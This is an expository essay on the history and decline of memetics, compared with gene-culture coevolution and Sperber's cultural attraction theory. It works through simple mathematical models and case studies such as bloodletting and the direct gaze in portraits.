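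Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people whom others admire. Henrich and the anthropologist Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that learners use other people's deference as a clue to who is worth learning from, since skill can be hard to judge. Chvaja reports a 2008 laboratory experiment in which Richard McElreath and his colleagues let participants see how well others had done. Participants imitated the more successful players, and when success was equal on average they imitated the more common strategy. The results are evidence for both kinds of copying, but they don't measure how strong either tendency is outside the laboratory.

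A content bias depends on the item itself. People may remember a story about a scandal better than one about drainage, whoever tells it. Content bias is the theory's closest equivalent to what Dawkins called psychological appeal.

The speed of cultural change also depends on how many people learn from each source. The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza pointed out that genes pass only from parents to offspring, while a single teacher can pass a custom to many pupils. A custom can therefore become established much faster than a gene could spread. When many people influence one newcomer, social pressure to do what the group already does slows change.

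None of these models requires cultural variants to be discrete or learners to copy them faithfully. A child whose parents pronounce a vowel differently may settle on a sound in between. She has copied neither pronunciation, but accents still run in families, and that resemblance is all the inheritance the theory requires. Henrich and Boyd later modelled a population in which culture evolves even though individuals copy very inaccurately.

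### Harmful customs without selfish ideas

Dawkins and Blackmore proposed selfish memes to explain customs that give their followers no genetic advantage. Boyd and Richerson explain such customs as a side effect of ways of learning that are usually beneficial. They were interested in the subject from the beginning, as shown by the title of their 1976 paper, *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model of the Conflict between Social and Biological Evolution*.

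Some arithmetic shows how the conflict can arise. Suppose that people who prefer small families raise half as many children as everyone else, but are three times as likely to become teachers, because they have more time to study. Children learn their preference from a parent 60 per cent of the time and from a teacher 40 per cent of the time. As long as the small-family preference is rare, its share of the population changes in each generation by a factor of about

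$$(1-t)\,\frac{b_S}{b_L} + t\,k$$

where $t$ is the chance of learning from a teacher, $b_S/b_L$ is the number of children that small-family people have relative to others, and $k$ is how many times likelier they are to teach. With these numbers the factor is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 3 = 1.5$. The preference spreads, although its holders have half as many children. If they were no likelier than other people to teach, the factor would be 0.7 and the preference would die out.

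In this example, the preference settles at exactly half of the population rather than spreading to everyone. Once many of the teachers hold it, its advantage in spreading through teaching shrinks, but it remains at a disadvantage in passing from parents to children.

Pupils in this story have good reason to learn from teachers, who know useful things, and they pick up the preference along with the rest. Prestige can have the same effect. A young man who wants to fish as well as the best fisherman in the village may copy his nets, his bait and his heavy drinking, because he can't tell which habits produced the catch. Copying everything is often sensible when the alternative is trial and error.

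Richerson and Boyd apply this reasoning to the fall in birth rates in modern societies, where people who postpone having children get further in the professions that influence others. That is plausible but hard to test, because schooling, contraception and the cost of raising children changed over much the same period. Blackmore takes the same fall as a sign that memes have escaped the control of genes, and gives effective birth control as an example.

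The same arithmetic applies to Dawkins's celibate priests. They have no children, so the first term is zero, and a rule of celibacy can spread from small beginnings if $t k$ is greater than 1. With the figures above, priests who keep the rule would have to be more than two and a half times as likely as others to end up teaching boys. A memeticist would say that the rule spreads because it promotes its own copying, and Boyd and Richerson would say that it spreads because boys learn from priests, but the numbers are consistent with both explanations.

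Boyd and Richerson expect harmful customs to be exceptions, spread by habits of learning that mostly benefit people, while Blackmore expects culture to drift ever further from what benefits genes. Chvaja observes that gene–culture theorists never ruled out harmful variants, and that memeticists made such variants their central claim without enough evidence.

Conformity and prestige don't explain well why a belief takes the form it does. During the witch trials, people may have believed in flying witches because their neighbours and judges did, but the same two biases could just as easily have spread a belief in witches who couldn't fly. Explaining the form of the belief requires looking at its content, and perhaps at a history of selection among different versions of it. Gene–culture theorists can accept such a history, since they allow selection to act on cultural variants as well as on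 people and groups, but they don't need it to explain every harmful custom.

### Three challenges

Memeticists gained their own journal in 1997, the online *Journal of Memetics*, subtitled *Evolutionary Models of Information Transmission*, but results were slow to follow. In *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*, a Times Higher Education reviewer describes reading Dan Sperber's response to a thought experiment of Dawkins's and briefly hoping that someone was about to run it as a real experiment. Nobody did, and the reviewer concluded that the promise of memetics still depended on substantial empirical findings.

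Bruce Edmonds, one of the journal's editors, described himself as agnostic about memetics. In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002), he warned that academics would look elsewhere unless the field could offer more than a way of looking at things. He quoted David Hull's advice at a conference in Cambridge, "Stop talking about Memetics and start doing it," and then set his colleagues three tasks.

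He wanted, to begin with, one conclusive case study of a cultural process that evolves in the narrow sense. Researchers would have to identify something physical, outside the mind, that people had copied accurately many times over. The lines of descent would have to be long and unbroken, because a thousand people who take an idea from the same book have produced only one generation of copies. Some identifiable advantage would have to go with success over a long period. And the numbers would have to agree with the mathematics of population genetics, of which Edmonds gave a theorem by George Price as an example:

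$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is a measurable feature of an item, $w$ is the number of copies it leaves, $\Delta z$ is the difference between an item and its copies, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the change due to selection, and the second is the change during copying.

Edmonds suggested nursery rhymes as a possible case, and they show how the theorem is useful. Suppose half the singers of a rhyme know a four-line version and each teach it to three children, while the other half know an eight-line version and each teach it to one child. The average length falls from six lines to five, entirely through selection. If the children also tend to forget a line, whichever version they learn, the average falls to four, but the extra loss isn't caused by selection. A historian who knew only that the rhyme had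 become shorter couldn't tell the two causes apart. Edmonds's other candidate was the legal phrase that has succeeded in court, which lawyers copy exactly to avoid giving a judge anything new to interpret.

Edmonds next asked for a refutable theory of when it helps to treat an idea as a self-interested meme. He gave a bus route as an example where it clearly doesn't. If he learns that the 192 from Stockport goes to central Manchester, he may tell a friend, but people who need the bus go back to the timetable, so any chain of tellers is short. The information survives because it is true and useful. A nursery rhyme may be different, if almost any rhythmic words would send a child to sleep and the ones that spread are just the most memorable. Edmonds imagined that the theory might compare what an item contributes to its own copying with what it contributes to its host's fitness. It would have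 to rely on information that researchers could obtain, which ruled out the detailed contents of people's minds.

Finally, Edmonds asked for a computer simulation in which a memetic process emerges by itself. The simulated individuals would have to behave in ways that outsiders, such as biologists, found believable. Imitation would have to arise from the individuals' interactions rather than being programmed in from the start, and the imitated patterns would then have to evolve in a process that became largely self-driven. He compared this to simulating the origin of life from chemistry.

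The demand for a case study was the most reasonable of the three, though it fitted badly with Dawkins's later view that memes reside in brains. Hofhuis and Boudry's history of the witch trials does not meet it. They give a plausible account of why some beliefs did better than others, but they have no counts of variants over time, and Edmonds had specifically advised against starting with complex human institutions.

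### The verdict of 2005

In the journal's last issue, published in 2005, Edmonds explained why he thought memetics had failed. *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015), a blog post by the writer William Benzon, quotes his main argument. Edmonds distinguished a broad approach, which models communication and other social phenomena as evolutionary processes, from a narrow one, which relies on a close analogy between memes and genes. He argued that the broad approach was continuing under other names and in other journals, but that the narrow one, the only one that deserved to be called memetics, had failed.

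Edmonds also complained that much of the work was redescription. People can describe a fashion as a population of competing replicators, but describing it that way doesn't give it any of the properties of one. He thought memeticists had been far too ambitious, trying to explain religion or consciousness before they had evidence or a detailed causal model of anything simpler. Benzon agrees, and says that memetics had the feel of "an intellectual get-rich quick scheme".

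The publication figures cited for the decline of memetics are unreliable. Chvaja credits Edmonds with showing that only 41 articles in the Web of Science database used the word "memetics" between 1986 and 2004. He also says that the *Journal of Memetics* published 41 original studies. The repeated number may be a coincidence, but it may equally be a mistake. Tim Tyler, who wrote a popular book on memetics, instead describes Edmonds's evidence as a plot of Google Scholar search results.

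In a short video, Tyler disputes the plot, which appeared to show mentions of memetics peaking in 2001 and then dropping steeply. Edmonds took this as a sign that memetics had been "a short-lived fad". Tyler repeated Edmonds's search in November 2008, looking for "memetic" but excluding "memetic algorithm", a computing technique, and found that the number of papers rose every year from 1990 to 2006. He attributes the apparent drop to a delay in Google Scholar, which takes a year or two to index new papers, so counts for the latest years always look low.

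This is a good objection, and it rules out the plot as evidence. But it doesn't show that memetics was healthy, because papers that attack memetics or use the word only in passing also count as mentions. Edmonds's other reasons don't depend on the plot. By his account, the journal closed for lack of good submissions, and Tyler doesn't name a study that met any of the three challenges.

### Chvaja's comparison

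Chvaja asks why memetics failed while gene–culture coevolution succeeded, although both began in the same decade as attempts to improve on sociobiology. He argues that this happened because memeticists debated what memes are and where to find them, while gene–culture researchers built models and tested them.

Researchers disagreed widely about what a meme was. Juan Delius defined it as a meaning stored in the connections between nerve cells, and thought the same meaning could be stored in different physical forms, as a song can be on vinyl or CD. Robert Aunger thought it was an electrical state of the cells. Aaron Lynch counted a memory as a meme only if it came from another memory, so a person who hears about an earthquake on the news has a meme of it, but a person who feels the earthquake does not. Others defined memes as things outside the head. Benzon argued in 1996 that pots, knives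 and written words are the memes, and that the ideas behind them are their effects. The geneticist Derek Gatherer preferred objects because researchers can count them. A 1998 symposium on memetics passed a motion calling for an end to debates about definitions.

Chvaja thinks this preoccupation arose because memeticists worked in the wrong order, starting from the general idea of a replicator and then looking for something that fitted it. Biologists already had Mendel's experiments on peas and the structure of DNA when Dawkins generalised from the gene to the replicator. Chvaja traces the memeticists' conviction that evolution needs a replicator to the arguments against group selection from which *The Selfish Gene* grew.

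Boyd and Richerson left the question open. They studied cultural traits as many biologists study animal behaviour, by measuring what individuals do without first identifying the genes involved. They also assumed that culture is mostly adaptive, so they could look for the advantages a trait gave. Chvaja's best example is milk. Most people lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, in early childhood. If keeping cattle gave an advantage to people who could go on drinking milk, the gene that allows this should be more common where people took up cattle farming earlier, and it is. Here a custom changed which genes spread, and maps of the gene can be used to test this explanation.

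Other tests are less impressive. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records from New Guinea to estimate that a custom could spread in 500 to 1,000 years if groups that had it outlasted groups that lacked it. Chvaja treats the result as support for cultural group selection, the theory that groups with better customs grow, absorb their neighbours or attract imitators. But the estimate shows only that the process is possible, and at that rate it is too slow to explain most of recent history. Chvaja also cites a 2010 study that linked a gene involved in brain chemistry to how collectivist different nations are. Geneticists have since become very wary of claims that link complex behaviour to a single gene.

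Memeticists found it harder to make predictions of this kind. Chvaja, citing the philosopher Stefan Linquist, notes that if ideas spread regardless of what they do for their hosts, customs should be distributed independently of local conditions. That is also the null hypothesis, so finding such a pattern would hardly count as a success for memetics. This criticism applies to the sweeping version of memetics, but memeticists could have tested narrower claims, such as that people repeat an idea more often if it includes a duty to warn others.

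Chvaja measures a theory's success by the number of scientists who work with it, which he says can't show its objective quality. He also compares only two cases, which differed in many other ways. Boyd and Richerson trained students who trained students of their own, while Chvaja describes memeticists as often "lonely thinkers". It is hard to know how much of the difference in testing came from the theories and how much from the number of people available to test them.

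### Other explanations

In *Betwixt the Popular and Academic*, Jesiek (2003) argues that the meme concept gained academic standing only after it had developed and spread among the general public. Chvaja also points to popular books that appeared without peer review. He draws on the historian Jeremy Burman, who argues that Dawkins's illustration changed character when others reprinted it. In 1981 Dennett and the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter included it in a best-selling collection about the mind, where readers could easily take it for a serious theory. Burman connects the later popularity of memes with the rise of individualism in Britain and the United States. Chvaja wonders whether the same ideology made memeticists unreceptive to cultural group selection, but he calls this speculation.

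The trouble may also lie in the concept itself. A post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, *dreams of memes and replicator machines*, argues that Dawkins arrived at the replicator by generalising from a gene that stores information digitally and is copied very accurately. Memes would need the same properties to be replicators in his sense, and the usual examples don't have them. On this view, spending less time on definitions and more on experiments wouldn't have helped memeticists much, because the results would have gone against them.

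In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White makes a related complaint about writers who define a meme as a selfish replicator. He argues that this is a hypothesis about cultural items, and that treating it as a definition makes it untestable. He thinks the hypothesis is false but that researchers should still analyse memes with Darwinian models, so in effect he keeps the word "meme" while adopting the rival theory.

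These explanations are compatible. A concept that reached the public before anyone had tested it would attract people more interested in the idea than in testing it. If it also fitted most of culture badly, those who did test it would tend to move on. Kate Distin's career fits this last part. She published *The Selfish Meme* in 2005, and in an appendix to her 2011 book on the same subject, *Cultural Evolution*, she explained why she had given up the word "meme".

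### What the defenders reply

Susan Blackmore admitted that there was still no science of memes some months before Edmonds's verdict, in her lecture *Why is there still no science of memes?* (Blackmore, 2005). She considered whether the idea was false, empty or untestable, whether the work was going on under other names, and whether people found its implications too frightening. She remained "incorrigibly optimistic" and claimed that research on imitation had confirmed several predictions of memetics. In *Dawkins’s Meme* (2006), she was still asking why there was no science of memes.

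Fear seems the least likely of her explanations, given how well the popular books sold. The suggestion that the work continued under other names agrees with Edmonds's account of the broad approach, but it is an awkward defence of memetics, because if researchers can do the same work without the concept of a meme, that is a reason to drop it.

Blackmore recognizes that it isn't enough for memes to exist; the concept must also explain something. In *Memetics does provide a useful way*, she illustrates this with an invented category, the "pleme", meaning a city street with plane trees in it. Anyone could count the plemes in Bristol and compare their cats and death rates with those of other streets, but they would probably learn nothing.

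Blackmore replies to Chvaja that critics of memetics have worried about units much more than memeticists have. She treats memes as information, so it doesn't matter to her whether they are in brains or on paper, or where one meme ends and the next begins. Her claim holds for her own work, and Chvaja himself says she doesn't address what memes are made of, but it doesn't hold for Lynch, Aunger, Gatherer or the others who published rival answers. She grants elsewhere in the same article that people have argued over whether memes are in the head or outside it without reaching consensus.

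She does better against Richerson and Boyd. They reject memes because cultural variants are not discrete and people don't replicate them faithfully, and she replies that no replicator is perfect. If genes copied themselves without error, there would be no variation and no evolution. Some memes, such as printed texts, have clear boundaries and accurate copies, while others, such as gestures, have neither. Her reply shows that imperfect copying doesn't rule out memes in principle, but not how much of culture people copy accurately enough for selection to build on.

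In August 2019 Blackmore wrote about a meeting of her discussion group, the MemeLab, and wondered whether memetics and the fast-growing study of cultural evolution were the same theory. "If they are the same, I might as well give up on memetics!" she wrote, in a passage that Chvaja quotes. She also asked whether any testable prediction would tell them apart. By 2024 she had decided that the theories differ over whether genes or memes ultimately benefit. This difference does not provide a testable prediction, because both theories allow for useful and harmful customs, and falling birth rates fit either.

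### The field since

Chvaja could name only two well-known scholars who were still active memeticists, Blackmore and Dennett, and Dennett died in April 2024. Years earlier, a review of *Darwinian Creativity and Memetics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews had compared memetics to a corpse that keeps rising because it doesn't know it is dead. A small literature survives. Blackmore's 2024 encyclopedia article cites new work by Michael Schlaile and his colleagues, who also want to treat memes as information rather than material things, and Hofhuis's book on witch-hunting came out at about the same time.

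In *Finding a Niche for Memetics in the 21st Century*, Gatherer (2005) proposed a more modest future for memetics, in which memeticists would use data and computer simulations to check other people's models of culture. He expected most of the results to be negative. Researchers do now test models of culture against large amounts of data, but mostly within the field of cultural evolution, which has a learned society and shared databases, including one on the history of religions. Scholars of internet memes study jokes and images online, and many do not use Dawkins's evolutionary theory.

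Even Blackmore's article shows that working scientists have found gene–culture coevolution more useful than memetics. It appears in an encyclopedia of animal behaviour, and much of it describes research on culture in other species. In one field experiment, researchers left nuts and stones for wild chimpanzees in West Africa during three study periods totalling a year. None of the chimpanzees began to crack the nuts, although other groups in the region do so routinely, which suggests that chimpanzees have to learn the skill from one another. Other researchers have watched chimpanzees follow the most successful nut-crackers, and biologists now look in many species for the transmission biases described in gene–culture coevolution, such as a tendency to copy the majority or high-status individuals. Blackmore doubts that many of these animal traditions involve memes, and she has the same doubt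 about the tits that opened milk bottles.

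## Cultural attraction: stability without copying

Conformity and prestige do not explain why people in many places end up with such similar stories, remedies and pictures. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that people rebuild these things more often than they copy them, and that the results are alike because people's minds and circumstances are alike. According to Edge's *An Epidemiology of Representations*, Sperber grew up in a household without religion, but his father deeply respected religious people. He became an anthropologist because he had wondered as a child how intelligent, decent people could be so badly mistaken.

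Dan Sperber calls the study of how ideas spread through a population the "epidemiology of representations", on the model of the study of disease. The comparison doesn't commit him to memes, because some conditions spread without infection. For example, heavy drinking can spread through a group of friends who were all susceptible to alcohol before they met. Researchers now usually call his approach cultural attraction theory.

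### What makes something a copy

Suppose that a nursery rhyme closely resembles the version people sang a century ago, and that an unbroken chain of singers connects the two. It seems natural to conclude that the singers copied it accurately. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, argues that this doesn't follow. He counts B as a replica of A only if three conditions hold:

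1. A is among the causes of B.
2. B resembles A in the relevant respects.
3. B gets the properties that make it resemble A from A itself.

Contagious laughter meets the first two conditions, since one person's laugh sets off another's and the two sound alike. It fails the third, because the second person already knew how to laugh. Blackmore excludes laughter from memes for the same reason, so she and Sperber agree on the principle but disagree about how much of culture resembles laughter.

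Sperber illustrates the third condition with two drawings. The first is a meaningless scribble. Someone looks at it briefly and draws it from memory, a second person does the same with that drawing, and so on down a line of people. They know nothing about the scribble except what is on the paper, so each person's mistakes pass to the next, and before long the drawings look little like the original. Someone given the drawings in a shuffled pile could put them in roughly the right order.

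The second drawing is a five-pointed star. People make mistakes with this too, perhaps by drawing one point too long, but the next person recognizes a star and draws one without copying the mistake. The mistakes don't accumulate, and the observer can't tell an early star from a late one. The star has high fidelity by the usual measure, but people draw it well because they already know what a star looks like. They use the previous drawing only to identify which familiar shape to draw. People do copy the scribble's shape from the previous drawing, and that shape disappears as the copying continues.

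Sperber was answering Dawkins, who had imagined a similar game in his foreword to Blackmore's *The Meme Machine*. One line of children draws a Chinese junk, and another learns to fold one out of paper. Dawkins expected the folded junks to survive better because the children would copy the instructions for folding, so one child's clumsy crease would not pass to the next. Sperber replied that a child never sees the instructions. She sees a crooked crease and works out that her teacher meant to fold the paper edge to edge, which is an inference from what she knows about paper and people. (Psychologists have since run chains of this general kind with people, and others have run them with language models.)

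A memeticist can still reasonably reply that the choice of shape was passed on accurately, since if the first person had drawn a square, the others would have too. People also learned what a star is from earlier stars. But a replicator, in Dawkins's sense, passes its own structure to its copies, and here most of the structure comes from the person drawing. The example is therefore strong evidence against treating each drawing as a replicator, but weaker evidence against the view that people learned what stars are through copying.

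Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give learning the word "dog" as an example that mixes copying and reconstruction. A child can imitate the sound, but she has to infer the meaning. If someone says "what a nice dog!" while they are both looking at a terrier, she must work out that the word covers all dogs, not just terriers, and no cats. Children learn grammar in much the same way, since adults seldom recite the rules. A student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake in her own notes is also reconstructing, and her spelling is closer to the standard than an exact copy would have been.

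### Attractors and what produces them

Rebuilding keeps an item stable only if different people rebuild it in similar ways. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin (2016) compares this to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than the original. If each copy is used to make the next, the pages eventually turn black, and every later copy matches the one before it. Someone who saw only the black copies would think the machine copied accurately, although it does so only for black pages.

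The black sheet is an attractor, a form that successive versions tend to change toward and then cluster around. Colour words are a less artificial example. Claidière and colleagues point out that a child learning "red" shifts its meaning toward the reds that her colour vision makes most salient, rather than copying the first example she hears or averaging them all. Other people's vision works much like hers, so the word keeps its meaning. Colour vision gives less support to "crimson" and "indigo", and they vary more from speaker to speaker, although a community that dyes cloth with indigo can use the cloth as a standard.

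Attraction theorists call the causes of such clustering "factors of attraction", and many of them are psychological. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's argument that successful gods are mostly like people, getting jealous and punishing wrongdoing, but break a few of our expectations by living for ever or reading thoughts. Such beings are easy to remember and reinvent. A malicious neighbour who can fly would fit the same pattern, which could help to explain why stories about witches resemble one another even where no trial connects them.

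Other factors depend on how people communicate. Hearers interpret a remark by asking what the speaker could have meant in that situation, and they weigh arguments and decide whom to trust. Writing preserves long narratives that few people could remember. Materials also shape what people make. *Cultural Attractors* (Claidière and Sperber, 2024) gives the example of dry stone walls, which people build without mortar in many parts of the world. No two stones are alike, so an apprentice can't simply repeat the teacher's movements. Gravity and the shapes of the local stones push builders toward similar solutions, and techniques for granite differ from those for limestone. One custom can also stabilize another. Claidière and colleagues mention shamanism, which gives hallucinations a respectable meaning, while the hallucinations seem to confirm the shaman's powers.

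An attractor is a statistical description of where versions cluster, and it exerts no force on them. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, quotes Sperber as saying that an attractor "does not physically 'attract' anything". Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, compare attractors to life expectancy, which summarizes when people die but does not cause their deaths. The story of Little Red Riding Hood is an attractor in this sense, but even the most typical telling of it is not.

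Critics have therefore complained that the theory is circular, because it explains why a story is common by calling it an attractor and calls it an attractor because it is common. Scott-Phillips and colleagues reply that the explanation has to come from a separate claim about the factors, and that this claim could turn out to be false. Their example is opposition to genetically modified food. They suggest that people intuitively think living things have an inner essence, which moving genes between species seems to corrupt. Researchers can test whether people think this way without looking at how many oppose the food. The reply answers the objection as long as researchers actually run such tests.

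### The matrix model

Claidière and colleagues treat replication as a special case of selection, and selection as a special case of evolution. They think much of culture evolves without replication or selection, and they use a table to show how this could happen.

Suppose that a village has two versions of a folktale. The villain is a wolf in version A and a bear in version B. Every storyteller trains exactly one successor. Apprentices who hear about a wolf keep the wolf 90 per cent of the time and change it to a bear 10 per cent of the time. Those who hear about a bear change it to a wolf 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because wolves seem more natural villains. Each entry in the table is the average number of new versions that one old version gives rise to:

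| | New wolf versions | New bear versions |
|---|---|---|
| Each wolf version | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Each bear version | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Claidière and colleagues write the entries as $I_{ij}$, the number of items of type $j$ that come from each item of type $i$. If $F_i(t)$ is the share of type $i$ at time $t$, the share of A one step later is

$$F_A(t+1) = \frac{\sum_i F_i(t)\, I_{iA}}{\sum_i F_i(t) \sum_j I_{ij}}$$

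The top line counts the new As and the bottom line counts everything new. Each row of this table adds up to 1, so the bottom line is 1 and the formula reduces to

$$p' = 0.9p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.5p$$

where $p$ is the share of wolf versions. If every storyteller starts with a bear, the wolf's share rises from nothing to 40 per cent, then 60, 70, 75 and 77.5. If everyone starts with a wolf, it falls to 90, 85 and 82.5. Either way the distance from 80 per cent halves with each generation, and the village settles there. Out of every hundred storytellers, eight of the eighty apprentices who hear about a wolf then switch to a bear, and eight of the twenty who hear about a bear switch to a wolf.

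No selection takes place in this village, because both versions leave exactly one successor. In Price's theorem, which Edmonds wanted memeticists to use, the selection term is zero throughout and all the change occurs in transmission. The village is also stable in a different way from a well-copied text, because the proportions of wolf and bear last while individual lines of descent keep changing. A line of storytellers keeps the wolf for ten generations on average before somebody changes it, and keeps the bear for only two and a half.

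If everyone who tells the bear version trains two apprentices instead of one, selection favours the bear, and the entries in the second row double to 0.8 and 1.2. The wolf's share still settles at about 63 per cent, because so many of the bear tellers' apprentices turn the bear into a wolf.

Claidière and colleagues give the pronunciation of "data" as an example. In their scenario, English speakers borrow the word from Latin, and at first nearly all say "dar-ta". Each utterance of either pronunciation leads to five more of the same kind. But "day-ta" fits the sound system of English better, so each "dar-ta" also leads to four utterances of "day-ta", while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 of "dar-ta". Starting from one "day-ta" in a thousand, the population settles at 86 per cent "day-ta". This happens because hearers convert "dar-ta" to "day-ta" more often than the reverse, even though both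 reproduce their own kind equally well and "dar-ta" gives rise to more utterances in total. The numbers are invented, so the example shows that conversion can produce this result, not that it did so in English.

The same format represents ordinary selection when nearly all the influence runs from each type to itself. If each A leaves four As and each B leaves five Bs, and hardly any change type, nearly all will eventually be Bs. In another case, no type directly produces its own kind. Hearing a folktale leads to a memory, which leads to further tellings. Suppose each person who remembers the tale tells it to six listeners, and listeners need to hear it five times on average before they remember it. Each memory then leads to $6 \times 0.2 = 1.2$ new memories, so the tale spreads. Memeticists have argued over whether the meme is the memory or the telling, but the question hardly matters in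 this table because both are links in the chain.

The table doesn't explain its entries, so researchers have to find out how often people turn bears into wolves and why. If the numbers are chosen freely, the table can reproduce almost any history. Claidière and colleagues present it as a rudimentary sketch.

### Bloodletting and portraits

Doctors in Europe bled their patients for centuries, usually without benefit. In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier (2015) considered whether the practice succeeded because it worked, because eminent physicians gave it prestige, or because people find the idea appealing. They searched a large collection of ethnographic records and found bloodletting in many unrelated societies, which used it for different complaints and in different ways. If it had succeeded because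 it worked, its uses should have been the same everywhere, and the prestige of European physicians can't explain its use among people who had never heard of them. They concluded that something in human psychology makes bleeding seem a sensible cure. In experiments with Americans, who have no such custom today, stories about bloodletting also survived retelling better than stories about some other treatments.

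The ethnographic argument depends on how many of these societies arrived at the practice independently, since Arab physicians and European colonists carried Greek medicine a long way. A newer experiment by Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, supports the general idea. Participants worked on a problem over several trials and then passed instructions to the next group. The researchers altered how the task looked to test what makes a useless solution last. They report that wasteful solutions that achieve nothing can develop and persist because of their cognitive appeal, and they name bloodletting as an example.

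Some scholars explain bloodletting by its social role instead. The philosopher K. Codell Carter argued that nineteenth-century treatments served to reinforce social and moral norms rather than to cure disease. *The Open Body Closed*, a study based on Swedish medicine of the period, calls this claim problematic because norms surround sickness everywhere. If Carter were right, the beneficiary would be the social order. Attraction theorists have to explain why doctors gave up bloodletting in the nineteenth century while human psychology stayed much the same. They can plausibly reply that medical theory and training are also factors of attraction, and that these changed. But then universal psychology explains why bloodletting is common around the world better than it explains the practice's history in any one country.

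The second case comes from Morin's *How portraits turned their eyes upon us* (2013). People, even babies, pay more attention to a face that looks straight at them than to one that looks away. Morin predicted that portraits would drift toward a direct gaze wherever painters were free to choose. Scott-Phillips and colleagues explain that the best places to test this are traditions where a norm once fixed the direction of the gaze and later relaxed. Morin examined two, Renaissance Europe and Joseon Korea, and found a gradual trend toward the direct gaze in both.

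Acerbi and Mesoudi add that direct-gaze portraits were more likely to appear in art books and became more popular over time. Individual painters didn't change their habits as they got older. The trend came from younger painters, who used the direct gaze more than the previous generation had, so the change happened when one generation learned from another. Morin also notes that the prestige of the famous older painters didn't stop the trend.

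Even so, the portraits can't show how the younger painters came to paint a direct gaze. They may have learned their teachers' style and turned the eyes toward the viewer, which would be attraction. Or they may have seen and imitated mostly the popular portraits, which happened to have a direct gaze, and that would be selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi raise this problem, and Morin concedes that his data can't distinguish the two. The study is good evidence that a psychological preference influenced a tradition of painting, but not that it did so without selection.

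### Who benefits?

Dennett argued that a benefit explains why something exists only if it feeds back into copying. In the wolf-and-bear village, wolf stories have no more successors than bear stories, so no such feedback can explain their success. If such cases are common, the answer to the *cui bono* question is often that nothing benefits. The direct gaze could become common in portraits without benefiting either the painters or the portraits. People pay attention to eyes for social reasons, and pictures changed as a result. Bloodletting didn't help patients, and on this account it could have become common without any advantage in being copied.

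When a cultural item looks designed, memeticists tend to infer that something benefits from the design. Claidière and colleagues agree that cultural items can look designed, but they explain it differently. Natural selection shaped people's eyes, ears and memories, and people adjust tunes, pictures and stories to suit them, so these items come to fit human faculties very well. The selection acted on our ancestors' genes and need not have acted on tunes. The threat of hell fire could have a similar history, if preachers in every generation reinvent it and doctrines that include it never win more converts than doctrines without it.

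"Nothing benefits" is still too strong as a general answer. Claidière and Sperber say that learners adapt what they observe to their own interests, so a cook who changes a recipe to suit her taste benefits from the change. Claidière and colleagues also accept that some items spread because they reproduce better than others. They want researchers to find out, case by case, how much of an item's success is due to selection, and think selection's share is probably larger for the sounds of words than for their meanings.

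### Is this a new theory?

Alberto Acerbi and Alex Mesoudi, who work in the tradition of Boyd and Richerson, doubt that attraction theory adds much to that tradition. They distinguish two senses of attraction. In the extended sense, it includes every process that pushes culture in some direction, including selection, conformity and prestige, so "attraction theory" becomes a new name for the existing study of cultural evolution. In the narrow sense, it means only that people transform what they learn in similar ways. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this narrow idea useful, but say that Boyd and Richerson had already modelled it in 1985 as "guided variation", in which people learn a custom, improve it by trial and error and pass on the improved version.

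Morin replies that guided variation separates two processes that happen together. In Boyd and Richerson's model, individual learning produces changes and social learning passes them on unchanged. He contrasts this with medieval scribes, who made many of their mistakes while trying to correct the text. When a scribe found an odd word, he used his knowledge of Latin to restore what he thought the author had written. Sometimes he repaired an earlier error, and sometimes he introduced a new one. Since the same habit preserved some texts and altered others, it makes little sense to attribute stability to one process and change to another. Scott-Phillips and colleagues make the same point about culture generally. They add that Boyd and Richerson mainly want to explain how humans adapted to their surroundings, while attraction theorists want to explain why customs take the forms they do.

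This difference is real but smaller than it appears in the debate. Morin admits that in practice it is often impossible to tell whether people transformed a custom while learning it or improved it afterwards.

Acerbi and Mesoudi also argue that whether people copy or transform an item depends on how closely one looks. Hardly anyone retells *Cinderella* word for word, but nearly everyone keeps the oppressed girl, the cruel stepmother and the prince, so people rebuild the sentences and preserve the plot. Likewise, if both versions in the folktale village count as "the tale with the dangerous animal", every apprentice copies perfectly and the 80 per cent goes unnoticed. Scott-Phillips and colleagues answer that the right level of detail depends on the hypothesis. A researcher who thinks local wildlife influences folktales has to record which animal appears, while one with no such hypothesis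 can ignore it. This is sensible advice, but it means nobody can say in general what proportion of culture people copy.

Henrich and Boyd also challenged this view in 2002, arguing that selection decides the outcome even when attraction is strong. In their model, as Acerbi and Mesoudi describe it, people may think of the moon as a being with wishes or as a lump of rock. Mixed views are hard to hold, so people drift toward one extreme or the other. If learners even slightly prefer to learn from people who lean toward the rock view, everybody ends up believing the moon is rock, however strong the attraction of the other view.

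Claidière and Sperber replied in 2007 that this result depends on assuming that the view learners favour is itself an attractor, and that nobody who comes under an attractor's influence ever escapes. If learners instead favour people with a particular mixed view, the population ends up at whichever extreme is closer to that view, an outcome that selection alone would not have produced. If people sometimes stray from one side to the other, as the storytellers do, the result depends on the relative strength of selection and attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this reply more convincing, but rightly say that only observation can show how strong each influence is in a particular case.

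### Four meanings of "attractor"

The philosopher Andrew Buskell raises the more basic problem that attraction theorists use their central term in four ways. It can mean a pattern in how individuals transform what they learn, a point around which versions cluster, a type that is becoming more common, or the state in which a population settles. These often coincide when transformation is the only process at work, which may be why few people noticed the difference.

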